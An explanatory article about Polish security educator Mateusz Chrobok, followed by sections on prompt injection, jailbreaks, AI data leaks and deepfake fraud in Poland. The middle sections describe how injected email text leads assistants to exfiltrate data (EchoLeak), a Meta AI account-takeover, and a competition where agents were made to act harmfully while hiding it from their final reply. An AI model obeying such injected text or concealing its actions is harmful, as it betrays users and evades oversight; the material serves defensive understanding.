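# Mateusz Chrobok's Polish-language videos on AI security and AI risk

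## Chrobok's career, channel and teaching

Mateusz Chrobok is a Polish cybersecurity practitioner, entrepreneur and teacher who makes videos, mostly in Polish, about online security, privacy and artificial intelligence. He runs a YouTube channel under his own name and founded the teaching platform uczmnie.pl ("teach me"). He also co-created AI_devs, a course for programmers who want to build software that uses AI models. His audience ranges from parents worried about a child's phone to professional developers.

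His AI material relies on three terms. A large language model (LLM), the core of ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read mail, browse the web or run code as well as answer. These tools matter for security because an error can result in an action, such as sending an email, rather than just a bad paragraph.

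### From phone security to fraud

Chrobok worked in phone security and fraud detection before moving to AI. According to Circle's *Mateusz Chrobok*, a profile on a platform that lists his courses, he works from Katowice and has done mobile security work at Samsung R&D Institute Poland and security consulting for businesses. Fintechna's *Mateusz Chrobok*, a short author biography, lists more than five years in Samsung research and development, and time as chief executive and chief technology officer of startups. Neither biography dates this work or names the startups.

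Chrobok's best-documented job is Head of Fraud Intelligence at Nethone, a Warsaw company that Hubert Rachwalski founded in 2016. Its software analyses thousands of attributes of each user session and uses machine learning to catch fraud in real time, according to the European Investment Fund's article *Nethone* (2020). Chrobok had the post by about May 2024, when he spoke at the Polish technology conference Infoshare, according to his speaker page from that time, *Mateusz Chrobok*. Fintechna lists him in the same role at Mangopay, a European payments company. The two entries probably describe one job, since About-Fraud reports that Nethone joined forces with Mangopay as part of an investment by Advent International.

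Fintechna also lists among his specialities behavioural biometrics, which recognises people by habits such as how they type or move a mouse, and explainable AI, which covers methods for showing why a model produced a given output. So his job involved machine learning, though in systems that flag suspicious customers rather than in chatbots. None of the biographies mentions research on language models or AI safety, and it seems fair to treat him as a security practitioner who follows AI closely.

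On the same 2024 page, Infoshare wrote that he was also security officer at Air Space Intelligence, an aviation software company, and that since 2021 he had been building MC Media, a company that makes explainers and webinars about complicated products. Infoshare's *Mateusz Chrobok*, the page for his May 2026 talk, describes him as head of several businesses, creator of uczmnie.pl and co-creator of AI_devs, and doesn't mention Nethone or Air Space Intelligence. He may have left both, or he may introduce himself differently now. Speakers tend to write these biographies themselves, so they are decent evidence of where he worked but not of what he achieved there.

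### The channel

Most of Chrobok's videos are shorts of about a minute, each on one piece of news. His long explainers usually come out on Sundays and run from around fifteen minutes to more than half an hour. A podcast feed with the same name as the channel carries both. My Podcast Data's *Mateusz Chrobok*, a page of statistics on that feed, has details of ten episodes from January 2025, of which eight last between 46 and 60 seconds and the other two last 17:40 and 25:22. Episode numbering had reached 492 by the end of that month.

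AI is one of several subjects Chrobok covers, alongside many items on leaks, scams and software updates. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of those ten January episodes is about AI. His feed, *Mateusz Chrobok*, carried ten more episodes between 6 and 19 March 2025, two of which dealt with AI. Topics in the other eight included the end of Skype, credit scoring, spyware in Serbia, a Windows driver vulnerability and the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

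An episode of 19 January 2025 about a raid on Bangladesh's central bank is a fair example of the long format. Its title translates as "Why do crises always break out at weekends?" The published description begins with an invitation to subscribe to his newsletter, followed by a tagline in his usual joking style, which says that people can now rob banks on a cinematic scale without long guns or a cutting torch, thanks to computers and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions.

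Seven sources follow: reports from the BBC and Reuters, an archived article from Asia News Network, a catalogue entry on the Dridex malware, a piece from the Polish security site Zaufana Trzecia Strona, a US sanctions record and an Interfax story about Russian banks and SWIFT. Chrobok then links a "relevant xkcd" web comic and his social media accounts.

The notes end with a timed chapter list and hashtags. After the introduction, the chapters cover SWIFT (0:48), access (3:47), a printer (8:18), the weekend (11:10), the transfers (13:36) and the culprits (18:47). The last chapter, at 22:20, is "Co Robić i Jak Żyć?" ("What To Do And How To Live?"). Chrobok closes his longer videos with this chapter, moving from the story to what viewers should do about it. Here it takes three minutes, about an eighth of the running time. It takes up nearly the same share of the next Sunday's episode, on leaked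 location data from Volkswagen cars. His interviews don't always include it, and his conversation about Bybit with Łukasz Mikuła of the security firm Monethic ends with lessons and a goodbye instead.

These notes are the most accessible written record of most of his output. They give the date, the subject, the order of topics and the sources he chose to show his audience, but not what he concluded from those sources, whether he agrees with them or what he recommended at the end. The Bangladesh notes, for example, show that he spent almost three minutes on the printer, but not what he thought of it. Notes for shorts contain even less, often just one sentence and a shortened link that doesn't show which outlet it leads to.

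Chrobok's tone can also make his views hard to judge from text alone. He dedicated a March 2025 video on AI failures to AI-sceptics, whom he says he sometimes fondly calls flat-earthers, and promised them examples showing that AI is good for nothing. Taken literally, the promise would make him a sceptic too, but the nickname suggests otherwise. The safest reading is that he was teasing them.

He also publishes in English as Matt Chrobok. The podcast-monitoring service Podstatus, in its entry *The MattChrobok’s Podcast*, lists 60 episodes in the English feed, the latest from 11 February 2026. This feed is much smaller than the Polish one, but its content is similar. Shorts of about a minute in *The MattChrobok’s Podcast* cover Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, Haribo power banks and fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. Occasional longer pieces include a 17-minute report from the Web Summit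 in Lisbon, which he attended at the European Union's invitation as a Digital Ambassador. The two feeds overlap. On 27 December 2025, for example, he posted a short about AI in video games to the Polish feed twice, once in each language.

### AI_devs and uczmnie.pl

AI_devs teaches people to build applications with language models. jarsonX, who took part in the fourth edition, describes it in *AI_devs* as a hands-on course in which students write programs to solve set tasks and submit their answers to the course's platform. It assumes some coding ability. The original material uses JavaScript, according to Krystkowiakk's *AIDevs.pl Repository*, a collection of solutions to the third edition that redoes every task in Python for people who prefer that language.

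Krystkowiakk lists four main topics for the third edition:

- agents that make decisions and draw on outside data
- "multimodal" applications, which handle voice and images as well as text
- business uses such as processing and classifying documents
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of documents and then adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them

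Security is not on the list. It may well come up in the lessons, since a course on agents could hardly avoid it, but neither jarsonX nor Krystkowiakk says how much. Judging by the available descriptions, AI_devs is a course in building things rather than a security course, despite Chrobok's reputation.

According to Krystkowiakk, Chrobok teaches the course with Adam Gospodarczyk, co-founder of EasyCart, and Jakub Mrugalski, creator of the newsletter unknowNews and a trainer at Niebezpiecznik.pl, a well-known Polish security site. Fajkowsky (2024) lists the same three instructors in *ai_devs3*, another participant's collection. It is unclear which of them wrote which lessons.

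Fajkowsky set up the collection on 10 November 2024, which dates the third edition to that autumn. By 16 March 2025 Chrobok was advertising "AI_devs3: Reloaded", apparently a second run of the third edition. jarsonX's work is from the later fourth edition. None of the three participants gives an enrolment figure.

The other teaching business, uczmnie.pl, aims at a wider public. Circle's *Uczmnie*, a promotional listing, names parents, professionals, small business owners and ordinary internet users as the platform's customers. It sells video courses on secure communication, phone security, computer vision, and setting up a home server and DNS (the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use). It also offers e-books on ethical hacking and prompt engineering (wording requests to an AI model). A newsletter covers new threats and AI developments, and people who take a course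 get two months in a closed support group. The platform existed by January 2025, when Chrobok was promoting its newsletter. In a short for Christmas 2025, he and the uczmnie.pl team told viewers that any of them could be their household's guardian angel and urged them to talk to their relatives about online threats.

Chrobok sells training in AI while warning people about AI, and he sometimes does both on the same page. The notes for his video on AI failures open with an advertisement for AI_devs, above the tagline and the sources. The link ends in the code "mcwpadki" (*wpadki* is Polish for "blunders"), which presumably lets the organisers count the customers who come from that video.

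Other long episodes also carry promotions. A December 2025 episode on Chrobok's *Mateusz Chrobok* feed, about the EU's proposal to scan private messages, links to a cheap virtual server (a rented share of a remote computer). The link is first in the list of sources and isn't labelled as a paid placement, his own product or a recommendation. Another episode that month links to his page on Patronite, a Polish site where audiences fund creators.

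Chrobok sells a course on building agents, which gives him a reason to present AI as useful and worth learning, and security courses, which give him a reason to present the internet as dangerous. Both businesses benefit from the message that the dangers are real and that individuals can handle them with training. Viewers might reasonably be more careful with the last part of that message, because some of the risks he covers depend on what banks, platforms and AI developers do, and no course for individuals fixes those. There is no sign in the notes that he bends facts to sell courses. He advertises openly in the AI failures notes, and viewers who doubt his claims can check them against his long source lists.

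### Reach and reception

Infoshare listed his YouTube audience at over 110,000 subscribers on its 2024 page and over 170,000 on its 2026 page. If both figures were current when published, the audience grew by roughly 55 per cent in about two years. Circle reports a following of more than 42,000 but doesn't name the platform, so it may be counting something else. The podcast feed has appeared briefly in foreign charts. My Podcast Data records it at number 44 in Apple's technology news category in Great Britain on 20 July 2025 and number 45 in Germany on 28 May, and each time it fell over the next two days. A small number of listeners can change the rankings in such a narrow category.

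He has a modest record as a conference speaker. He gave half-hour talks at Infoshare on 23 May 2024, about data, AI, privacy and digital identity, and on 21 May 2026, under the title "When AI Does whatever it wants". He also spoke at DEF CON 33, the 2025 edition of the large American hacker conference, about how authentication (proving who you are to a computer) has changed over the years. He gave that talk at the Crypto & Privacy Village, a specialist gathering within the conference, rather than on a main stage, and published the half-hour recording in January 2026. The invitation suggests that other security people think his views are worth hearing, but it has little bearing on his claims about AI, which were not his topic there.

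Independent coverage of Chrobok is scarce. Web and news searches turn up no interviews with him in the Polish press, no awards and no published criticism of his work, though a few searches can miss a magazine interview or a radio appearance. Nearly everything known about him comes from his own feeds, biographies that he probably supplied and the notes of people who paid for his course. The audience figures show that many people have chosen to receive his videos, but there is no evidence either way on whether they act on his advice or whether any bank or ministry listens to him.

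## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks from AI assistants

An AI assistant can expose private information when an outsider tricks it, or when the company behind it collects and keeps more than users expect. Chrobok's episode descriptions deal mostly with the second problem. In 2025 he made shorts on Meta training AI on people's posts, on a court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats, and on Microsoft Recall, which takes pictures of the user's screen. He has mentioned attacks on the assistants themselves only briefly.

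The clearest example of Chrobok covering these topics is a video of 4 January 2026 from 39C3, the Chaos Computer Club's hacker conference in Hamburg. He lists 18 talks, including "Skynet Starter Kit: From Embodied AI Jailbreak to Remote Takeover of Humanoid Robots". He spends about five minutes on the five talks listed for the second day, including this one, so he probably spends about a minute on it. His Infoshare talk of May 2026, "When AI Does whatever it wants", may have been about AI agents, but only the title is public.

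Chrobok doesn't mention prompt injection by name in the descriptions he published in several stretches of 2025 and early 2026, so there is no documented example, explanation or advice from him on it. He may cover it in AI_devs, whose lessons are for paying participants. Prompt injection is relevant to his work either way because he teaches people to build agents, and an agent's builder largely decides how much harm an injection can do.

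### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for a name or a password, and a badly built site runs them. Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022 and has followed the newer attack since then in *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

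Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a new email, and the sender has written a command into it:

1. The software puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one prompt. The model receives all of it as a single stream of text.
2. Somewhere in that stream is the sender's command, perhaps telling the assistant to look up a confidential file and send it elsewhere.
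3. The model follows the command, although it should have treated the email as something to summarise.
4. The model asks a connected tool to fetch the file and send it. The tool receives a valid request and carries it out.

Developers label the source of each part of the prompt and train models to prioritize the developer's instructions and the user's request. This training makes models less likely to obey a stranger's text, but doesn't guarantee that they won't. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* explains that a model has no fundamental way to distinguish a trusted command from text on a random website, and that an attacker can hide that text from human readers.

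Max Corbridge, an ethical hacker who heads Secure Agentics, compares the present to the early web, when SQL injection was everywhere and adoption ran far ahead of security. His comparison, from SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), fits the pace of adoption but would be too optimistic as a forecast, since web developers had a fix available and mainly needed to use it. Corbridge says the leading AI laboratories describe prompt injection as effectively unsolvable.

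EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and made public in June 2025, shows how prompt injection can lead to a data leak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions, and send confidential information to the attacker.

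The employee didn't have to click anything, as GÉANT (2026), the association of Europe's research networks, stresses in conference slides. The slides list the flaw under its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. For comparison, React2Shell, a flaw in ordinary web software that Chrobok covered in a long video in December 2025, scored 10.

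GÉANT describes the possible loss from EchoLeak as all of a victim's Microsoft 365 data. In practice, an attacker could take only what Copilot can reach on the employee's behalf, but in an office that may be nearly everything that matters. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and reported no affected customers. The fix closed one route but left the weakness in how models read text. The usual advice not to click suspicious links in email would not have protected anyone from EchoLeak.

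AI browsers expose people at home to the same problem. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, one such browser, in October 2025. According to the University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025), its assistant can see every open tab, fill in forms, click buttons and move between pages as the user would. SlashGear adds that such browsers need access to email, calendars, contacts and payment details to be really useful. A command planted in a shopping page could then reach a mailbox open in another tab, and ordinary browsers are designed to prevent that kind of access between sites.

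### Jailbreaks and over-helpful assistants

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who is attacking whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023) gives the example of lock-picking, which ChatGPT refused to explain because the information could help someone break the law. Hobbyists looked for wording that would get an answer anyway. The article also reports the view of Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, that jailbreaks give people a sense of control over a new technology but are also a kind of warning.

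In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user, usually without the user's knowledge. A company can suspend the account of a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but suspending the user's account after an injection would penalize the victim. An outsider may also combine the two methods by planting text that uses a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals.

The talk on Chrobok's 39C3 list is about jailbreaks in robots. A robot that accepts a forbidden instruction can carry it out itself, whereas if a chatbot gives lock-picking instructions it should have refused to give, a person still has to pick the lock. The title also refers to remote takeover, which goes well beyond a jailbreak, but the title alone doesn't explain how the speakers got from one to the other or which robots they tested.

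Some attacks fit neither description. 404 Media's podcast episode *Hackers Asked Meta AI To Let Them In. It Worked* describes one. Hackers asked Meta's assistant to change the email address on someone else's Instagram account, and it did. Whoever controls that address can generally reset the password. The hackers hid nothing in a document, and changing an email address is a normal request when it comes from the account's owner.

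Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its authority for someone who has none. A better-trained model would help a little, but the dependable fix is for the account system to run an ordinary check on who is making a request before it changes anything, regardless of the assistant's output.

### How well agents resist

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used a large public competition to measure how well agents resist such attacks. Mateusz Dziemian, the study's first author, summarised it for a talk in June 2026. The figures here come from the talk's announcement, AI Safety Poland's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An injection is "indirect" when the command arrives in outside material, such as an email or a code repository, instead of being typed by the user.

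Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. The agents in these scenarios called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Competitors had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because most users read only that reply. For example, an agent could send out a private file, then truthfully report that it had finished the summary without mentioning the file.

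The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts, or nearly 600 each, and 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

Because attackers can try again, a rate of 0.5 per cent is less reassuring for attacks than it might be for accidents. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). At 8.5 per cent, ten attempts would give about a 59 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and competitors use many of them on ideas that could never work, so these calculations only show how fast small chances add up.

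An attacker who has found an attack that works can also reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and between model families. Willison reported in 2026 that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on the default protection of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Rehberger says the attack works 80 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the low success rates in the competition, which also counted the failed attempts made before finding a good attack.

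More capable models were only slightly more robust in Gray Swan's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very capable but the easiest to attack. So it seems unwise to expect the problem to disappear as models improve at other things.

Some caution about the study is reasonable because its co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and because Gray Swan, which sells testing, has an interest in people worrying about attacks. But staff of the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards are also co-authors, and Gray Swan gave both institutes the full data. Outsiders can check at least part of the work, since Gray Swan published the competition environment and 95 attacks on the Chinese model Qwen that had failed against every closed model. It plans quarterly updates.

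### Limiting the damage

Filters and extra training make injections rarer, but they often fail against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Attacks tailored to each defence beat most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. The defences' inventors had generally reported far lower success rates for attacks that weren't tailored.

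A sensible builder therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and limits what it can do as a result. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which Willison discussed in the same post, allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities at once: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

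An email assistant easily ends up with all three, because it reads messages from strangers, searches a private mailbox and sends replies. Its builder could let it draft replies but make the user press "send", so that an injected command couldn't send data out automatically. The rule is a good minimum, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent with no private data could still read a malicious page and then delete its owner's work.

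OpenAI took a partly similar approach with Atlas. According to Fortune (2025), Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, described systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, and two features for users. "Logged out mode" lets the assistant browse without the user's account credentials. "Watch Mode" is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites.

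Logged-out mode seems the stronger protection, since an injected command can't empty an account that the agent has never entered, but it also prevents the agent from doing the errands that make people want one. Watch Mode depends on the user paying attention to the agent, whose main appeal is that it can work unsupervised. It does at least direct that attention to the agent's actions, which competitors in Gray Swan's contest didn't need to hide as long as the final reply showed no sign of the attack. Willison wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch was how little OpenAI had explained about its protections.

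GÉANT advises organisations to start by mapping every place where AI acts on its own, because they can't restrict an agent they have forgotten about. People at home can similarly check which accounts an assistant can open and disconnect those it doesn't need. This is free and also works against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

### Leaks that need no attacker

Chrobok covered data before he covered agents. In May 2024 he gave a talk on a developer stage at Infoshare, with a Polish title that translates as "Data and AI: Monetisation, Privacy and Digital Identity in the New Era of Technology". The title lists monetisation first, which suggests an interest in who earns money from personal data. No recording or summary of the talk has surfaced, so his argument is unknown. His 2025 shorts give a better idea of what worries him.

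On 26 May 2025 Chrobok published a video with the tagline "Train with Meta, whether you want it or not." Its hashtags include "rodo", the Polish abbreviation for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The next day Meta began training its AI models on public posts and comments by adult users in the EU, and on their conversations with its assistant. A German court had refused to stop the training four days before it began.

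The tagline is a fair description of the default, because Meta took silence as permission and people who never saw the notice had no say in practice. Taken literally, it goes too far, because Meta offered users a form for objecting. Someone who objects late can keep their posts out of later training, but there is no practical way to remove one person's posts from a finished model. Someone without an account may still appear in a friend's public post.

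The second short, from 18 June 2025, was about deleted chats. Chrobok said that OpenAI used to erase them after 30 days but had just had to change its rules. The change resulted from a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, which wanted evidence of people using ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. On 13 May, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost.

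If a user with an ordinary ChatGPT account deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, it vanished from their history at once, as it would have before the order. OpenAI would normally have erased its own copy by about 1 July. Under the order, OpenAI instead moved the copy to separate storage, where a small legal and security team could access it, and kept it past that date.

The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to its 30-day practice, which would have applied to a chat deleted that October. The change helped less with the June chat, because material that OpenAI had already set aside stayed available for the lawsuit. Chrobok's short was accurate when he made it, but someone who watches it today could wrongly conclude that OpenAI still keeps every deleted chat. Whether a deleted chat is erased depends on the company's policy, which a court can override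 without asking the users.

On 18 August 2025, Chrobok described Microsoft Recall as taking screenshots of absolutely everything people do on their computers. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, then postponed it after security researchers showed how easily malicious software could read the stored history. In April 2025, Microsoft released a revised version that encrypts the pictures, keeps them on the computer, and requires the user's face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them.

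"Absolutely everything" is an exaggeration. Recall runs only on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, a class of newer machines, stays off until the user turns it on, and has filters for sensitive content. But Chrobok's concern is still valid despite these safeguards, because a searchable record of months of activity is a valuable target for a thief, or for a partner who knows the PIN. The record also holds messages from people who never agreed to be recorded, which is why the messaging app Signal began blocking such screenshots by default on Windows in May 2025. Atlas has a related feature, "browser memories", which logs the sites people visit and what they do there, according to the University of Sydney.

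Many leaks start when users paste something confidential into a chatbot. In June 2026 Konrad Komornicki, deputy head of Poland's data protection authority, warned about "shadow AI", the use of AI at work without telling the employer. He said up to 54 per cent of employees who use AI tools may be doing this (UODO, 2026). Employers who don't know which data has gone into which tool can't account for personal data as the GDPR requires.

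The danger is especially clear for journalists, who may have sources to protect. NASK's *Przewodnik po cyberbezpieczeństwie i sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), a media guide from Poland's state research institute for computer networks, argues that journalists now need to know both how to use AI tools and how to recognise their traps. A reporter who pastes an interview transcript into an unapproved chatbot gives it to another company, and a later court order like the one against OpenAI could require that company to keep the transcript long after the reporter deletes it.

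## Deepfakes, cloned voices and fraud

A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in their voice. In Poland, fraudsters use both to advertise fake investments with the faces of politicians, doctors and businesspeople, and to phone people in a relative's voice.

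Chrobok's job at Nethone was to catch fraud, but his videos on deepfakes and fraud deal mostly with the platforms that carry the fakes. There is no known video or interview of his about voice cloning or a particular Polish deepfake, and no documented advice from him on what to do when a scammer calls posing as a crying grandchild.

### From a recording to a payment

A fraudster first needs recordings or pictures of the person they want to imitate. Public figures already have plenty online, and a small amount is enough to imitate a private person. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) puts the necessary sample at roughly 3 to 10 seconds of speech. Kamil Malinka, a researcher at Brno University of Technology, told Šlerka that any YouTube video or public presentation would do. This step is the hardest to interrupt because, although people can make their profiles private, teachers and salespeople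 can't stop talking in public. Chrobok has published hundreds of recordings of his own voice.

The fraudster can then type words for text-to-speech software to speak in the victim's voice, or speak and have voice-conversion software change the voice. Malinka says attackers almost always choose text-to-speech because it sounds better, and they prepare the recording in advance. For video, they can match the lips in genuine footage to a false soundtrack. According to Radio Kraków's *Prezydent w reklamie Bitcoin Trader AI*, fraudsters used two real speeches, one of them about judicial appointments, to make an advertisement featuring the Polish president. Companies that sell voice tools could require proof of consent, but attackers can also run such software on their own computers.

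These phone calls follow a script because the recording is prepared in advance. In July 2025 an American, Sharon Brightwell, saw her daughter's number on her phone and heard her daughter's voice say that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man who introduced himself as the daughter's lawyer soon took over and asked for $15,000 in bail, which Brightwell handed over in a box. The cloned voice only had to speak for a moment, and the man dealt with any questions.

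A Polish case described by the University of Economics in Katowice began similarly. A mother heard her son Adam's voice on the phone, believed he had been in an accident and started to cooperate. Her daughter, who was with her, called Adam on his own number. He was at work and knew nothing about any accident.

Ringing back works because the fraudster can fake an incoming call but doesn't have Adam's phone. The European Banking Authority's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), a leaflet available in Polish, also advises families to agree on a secret phrase. Šlerka suggests asking a question that only the real caller could answer. A phrase is probably safer than a question about family history, because a fraudster may find the answer on social media. But a frightened person may forget the phrase, while ringing back needs no preparation.

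Companies can build the same check into their rules. In January 2024, a finance officer at the Hong Kong branch of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and was tricked into making 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million. If Arup had required confirmation through a separate channel, the quality of the deepfakes would have mattered much less.

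Investment fraud usually starts with an advertisement. CERT Polska, the national computer security incident response team within NASK, describes these advertisements in *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024). They include promises of easy money from celebrities and pictures altered to show celebrities beaten up or in hospital. The advertisement leads to a fake website, where the fraudsters try to get contact details and eventually a deposit. A platform can reject the advertisement, a telecoms company can block the website, and a bank can hold the transfer.

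Fraudsters then target some victims again. NASK's media guide, by Adamczyk, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz and colleagues, describes fake offers of help to people who have already lost money. These offers discourage victims from going to the police, and increasingly use police officers' faces to do so.

### How common it is in Poland

Polish institutions publish many figures on online fraud, but most don't count deepfakes separately. CERT Polska (2026) registered 19,400 incidents in January 2026, 119 per cent more than a year earlier, and computer fraud was by far the most common type. In February it registered 18,500, up 68 per cent on a year earlier. Both totals were below the average of the previous twelve months, so the steep annual increases partly reflect low numbers in early 2025.

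Fake investments account for much of the growth. The telecoms operator Orange Polska (2025) blocked more than 140,000 fake domains (web addresses) in two summer months of 2025, over three times as many as in the same months of 2024. Nearly 70 per cent led to fake investments, compared with 45 per cent the year before. These figures imply that the number of fake-investment domains more than quadrupled. In its report for 2025, the financial supervisor's security team, CSIRT KNF, also calls fake investments the dominant fraud.

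CERT Polska's public Warning List of malicious domains passed 500,000 entries at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (CERT Polska, 2026). In December alone, it added more than 16,000 domains that imitated news sites to advertise fake investment platforms. These totals measure how much fraudsters produce rather than how much people lose, and one campaign can use thousands of addresses. Robert Grabowski, who heads Orange's security team, says in Orange Polska (2026) that this kind of fraud is now automated and runs on a mass scale.

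Ewelina Bartuzi-Trokielewicz of NASK, quoted in XYZ's *When automation fails*, says that in one month her team found more than 12,000 scams and duplicated materials that used images of well-known people. Many were presumably copies of the same clips, since she says fraudsters replicate the largest campaigns thousands of times. In NASK's analysis of deepfake incidents, 93 per cent of the items had a fully synthetic soundtrack, and 69 per cent had both synthetic sound and synthetic pictures.

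### Looking closely

In a video of 11 January 2026, Chrobok answered 28 questions from viewers and linked a systematic review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025), by Klaire Somoray, Dan Miller and Mary Holmes. He answered the questions in less than 18 minutes, so he can't have spent long on the review. It covers 40 studies from 30 publications. Detection accuracy varied widely between studies, and training had mixed results. The studies were hard to compare because they measured performance in different ways.

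Alexander Diel and colleagues analysed 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and calculated an average accuracy of about 55.5 per cent. The margin of error included 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

Šlerka cites a much lower figure of 24.5 per cent for high-quality deepfakes and calls it worse than a random guess. But a low score on fakes alone may show that people tend to trust videos, rather than that they are worse than chance at telling fake from genuine. Someone who trusts every video will score zero on the fakes and 100 per cent on the genuine ones.

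Fraudsters rely on trust, though. Participants in these studies usually know that some clips are fake, while victims have no such warning. Malinka says his team found that detection falls to virtually zero without one. In a survey by the security companies ESET and DAGMA, reported by Poland Insight (2026), one in three respondents admitted believing a deepfake. The true share is probably higher, because people can only admit to believing fakes they later discovered.

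Official advice still includes looking closely. A poster from UODO, the data protection authority, lists distorted details, inconsistent lighting and a lack of emotion among the warning signs. Adamczyk and colleagues add metallic echoes, sudden Russian or English accents and bad Polish, such as a synthetic patient saying that he, too, "had a prostate". They also explain how fraudsters hide such flaws, for example by adding film grain or filming the fake on another screen.

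Radio Kraków recommends a "silence test", because the fake president's pauses had no breathing or background noise. The test works for that clip, but Adamczyk and colleagues report that fraudsters increasingly add street noise or music to cloned voices. A visible flaw is a good reason to reject a video, but a video without one may still be fake. The better advice on UODO's poster is to contact the person directly, which works equally well against a perfect fake.

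### Meta's responsibility

Chrobok directs most of his anger about fraudulent advertisements at Facebook, which sells the space. In *The scammer is always right*, Chrobok (2025) said that Facebook should face charges of taking part in an organised criminal group. He added that he wasn't exaggerating, then conceded that "organised" might be a bit of a stretch. He spends about six minutes of the video on advertisements. His four linked sources are three articles about scams that exploit Tesla, Elon Musk and other big names, and an EU page on the rules for very large platforms. They support the claim that Facebook carried fraudulent advertisements and has legal duties, but they don't support a criminal charge.

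Six months later, Reuters published better evidence, an investigation based on Meta's internal documents. In January 2026, Chrobok cited the investigation's best-known figure in two shorts, one in Polish entitled "Why is Meta evil?" and one in English. He said in both that Meta had officially admitted that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, came from advertisements linked to fraud.

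The number is real, but he describes it wrongly in two ways. It comes from an internal projection that Reuters obtained, not an official admission, according to the text of the investigation in Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The projection also covered banned goods and services, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, not only scams. Income from scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud was about $7 billion a year, or a little over 4 per cent of revenue, according to another document.

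Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate advertisements and that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

How Meta treats suspects matters more to Chrobok's argument than the exact percentage. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems estimate at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charges suspects below that threshold higher prices. Stone says the higher prices are meant to make suspects less competitive, and that scam reports fell in testing. A high threshold also protects honest businesses from mistaken bans. But in early 2025 Meta told the team that vets advertisers not to take actions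 costing more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, though Stone says this was not a hard limit.

Meta's record in China is harder to defend. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned advertisements from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team had always been temporary, but the amount of fraud still evidently depends partly on how hard Meta tries to stop it. This supports Chrobok's view that the platform shares responsibility, but not his accusation of criminal conduct, which would require proof that people at Meta knowingly worked with the fraudsters.

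Polish institutions have their own complaints. According to CERT Polska (2024), Facebook temporarily removed a link that the organisation had posted in November 2024 to its analysis of social media fraud. CERT Polska (2025) acknowledged that in March 2025 Meta brought to the EU a system that looks for public figures' faces in scam advertisements, but those people have to provide their data first.

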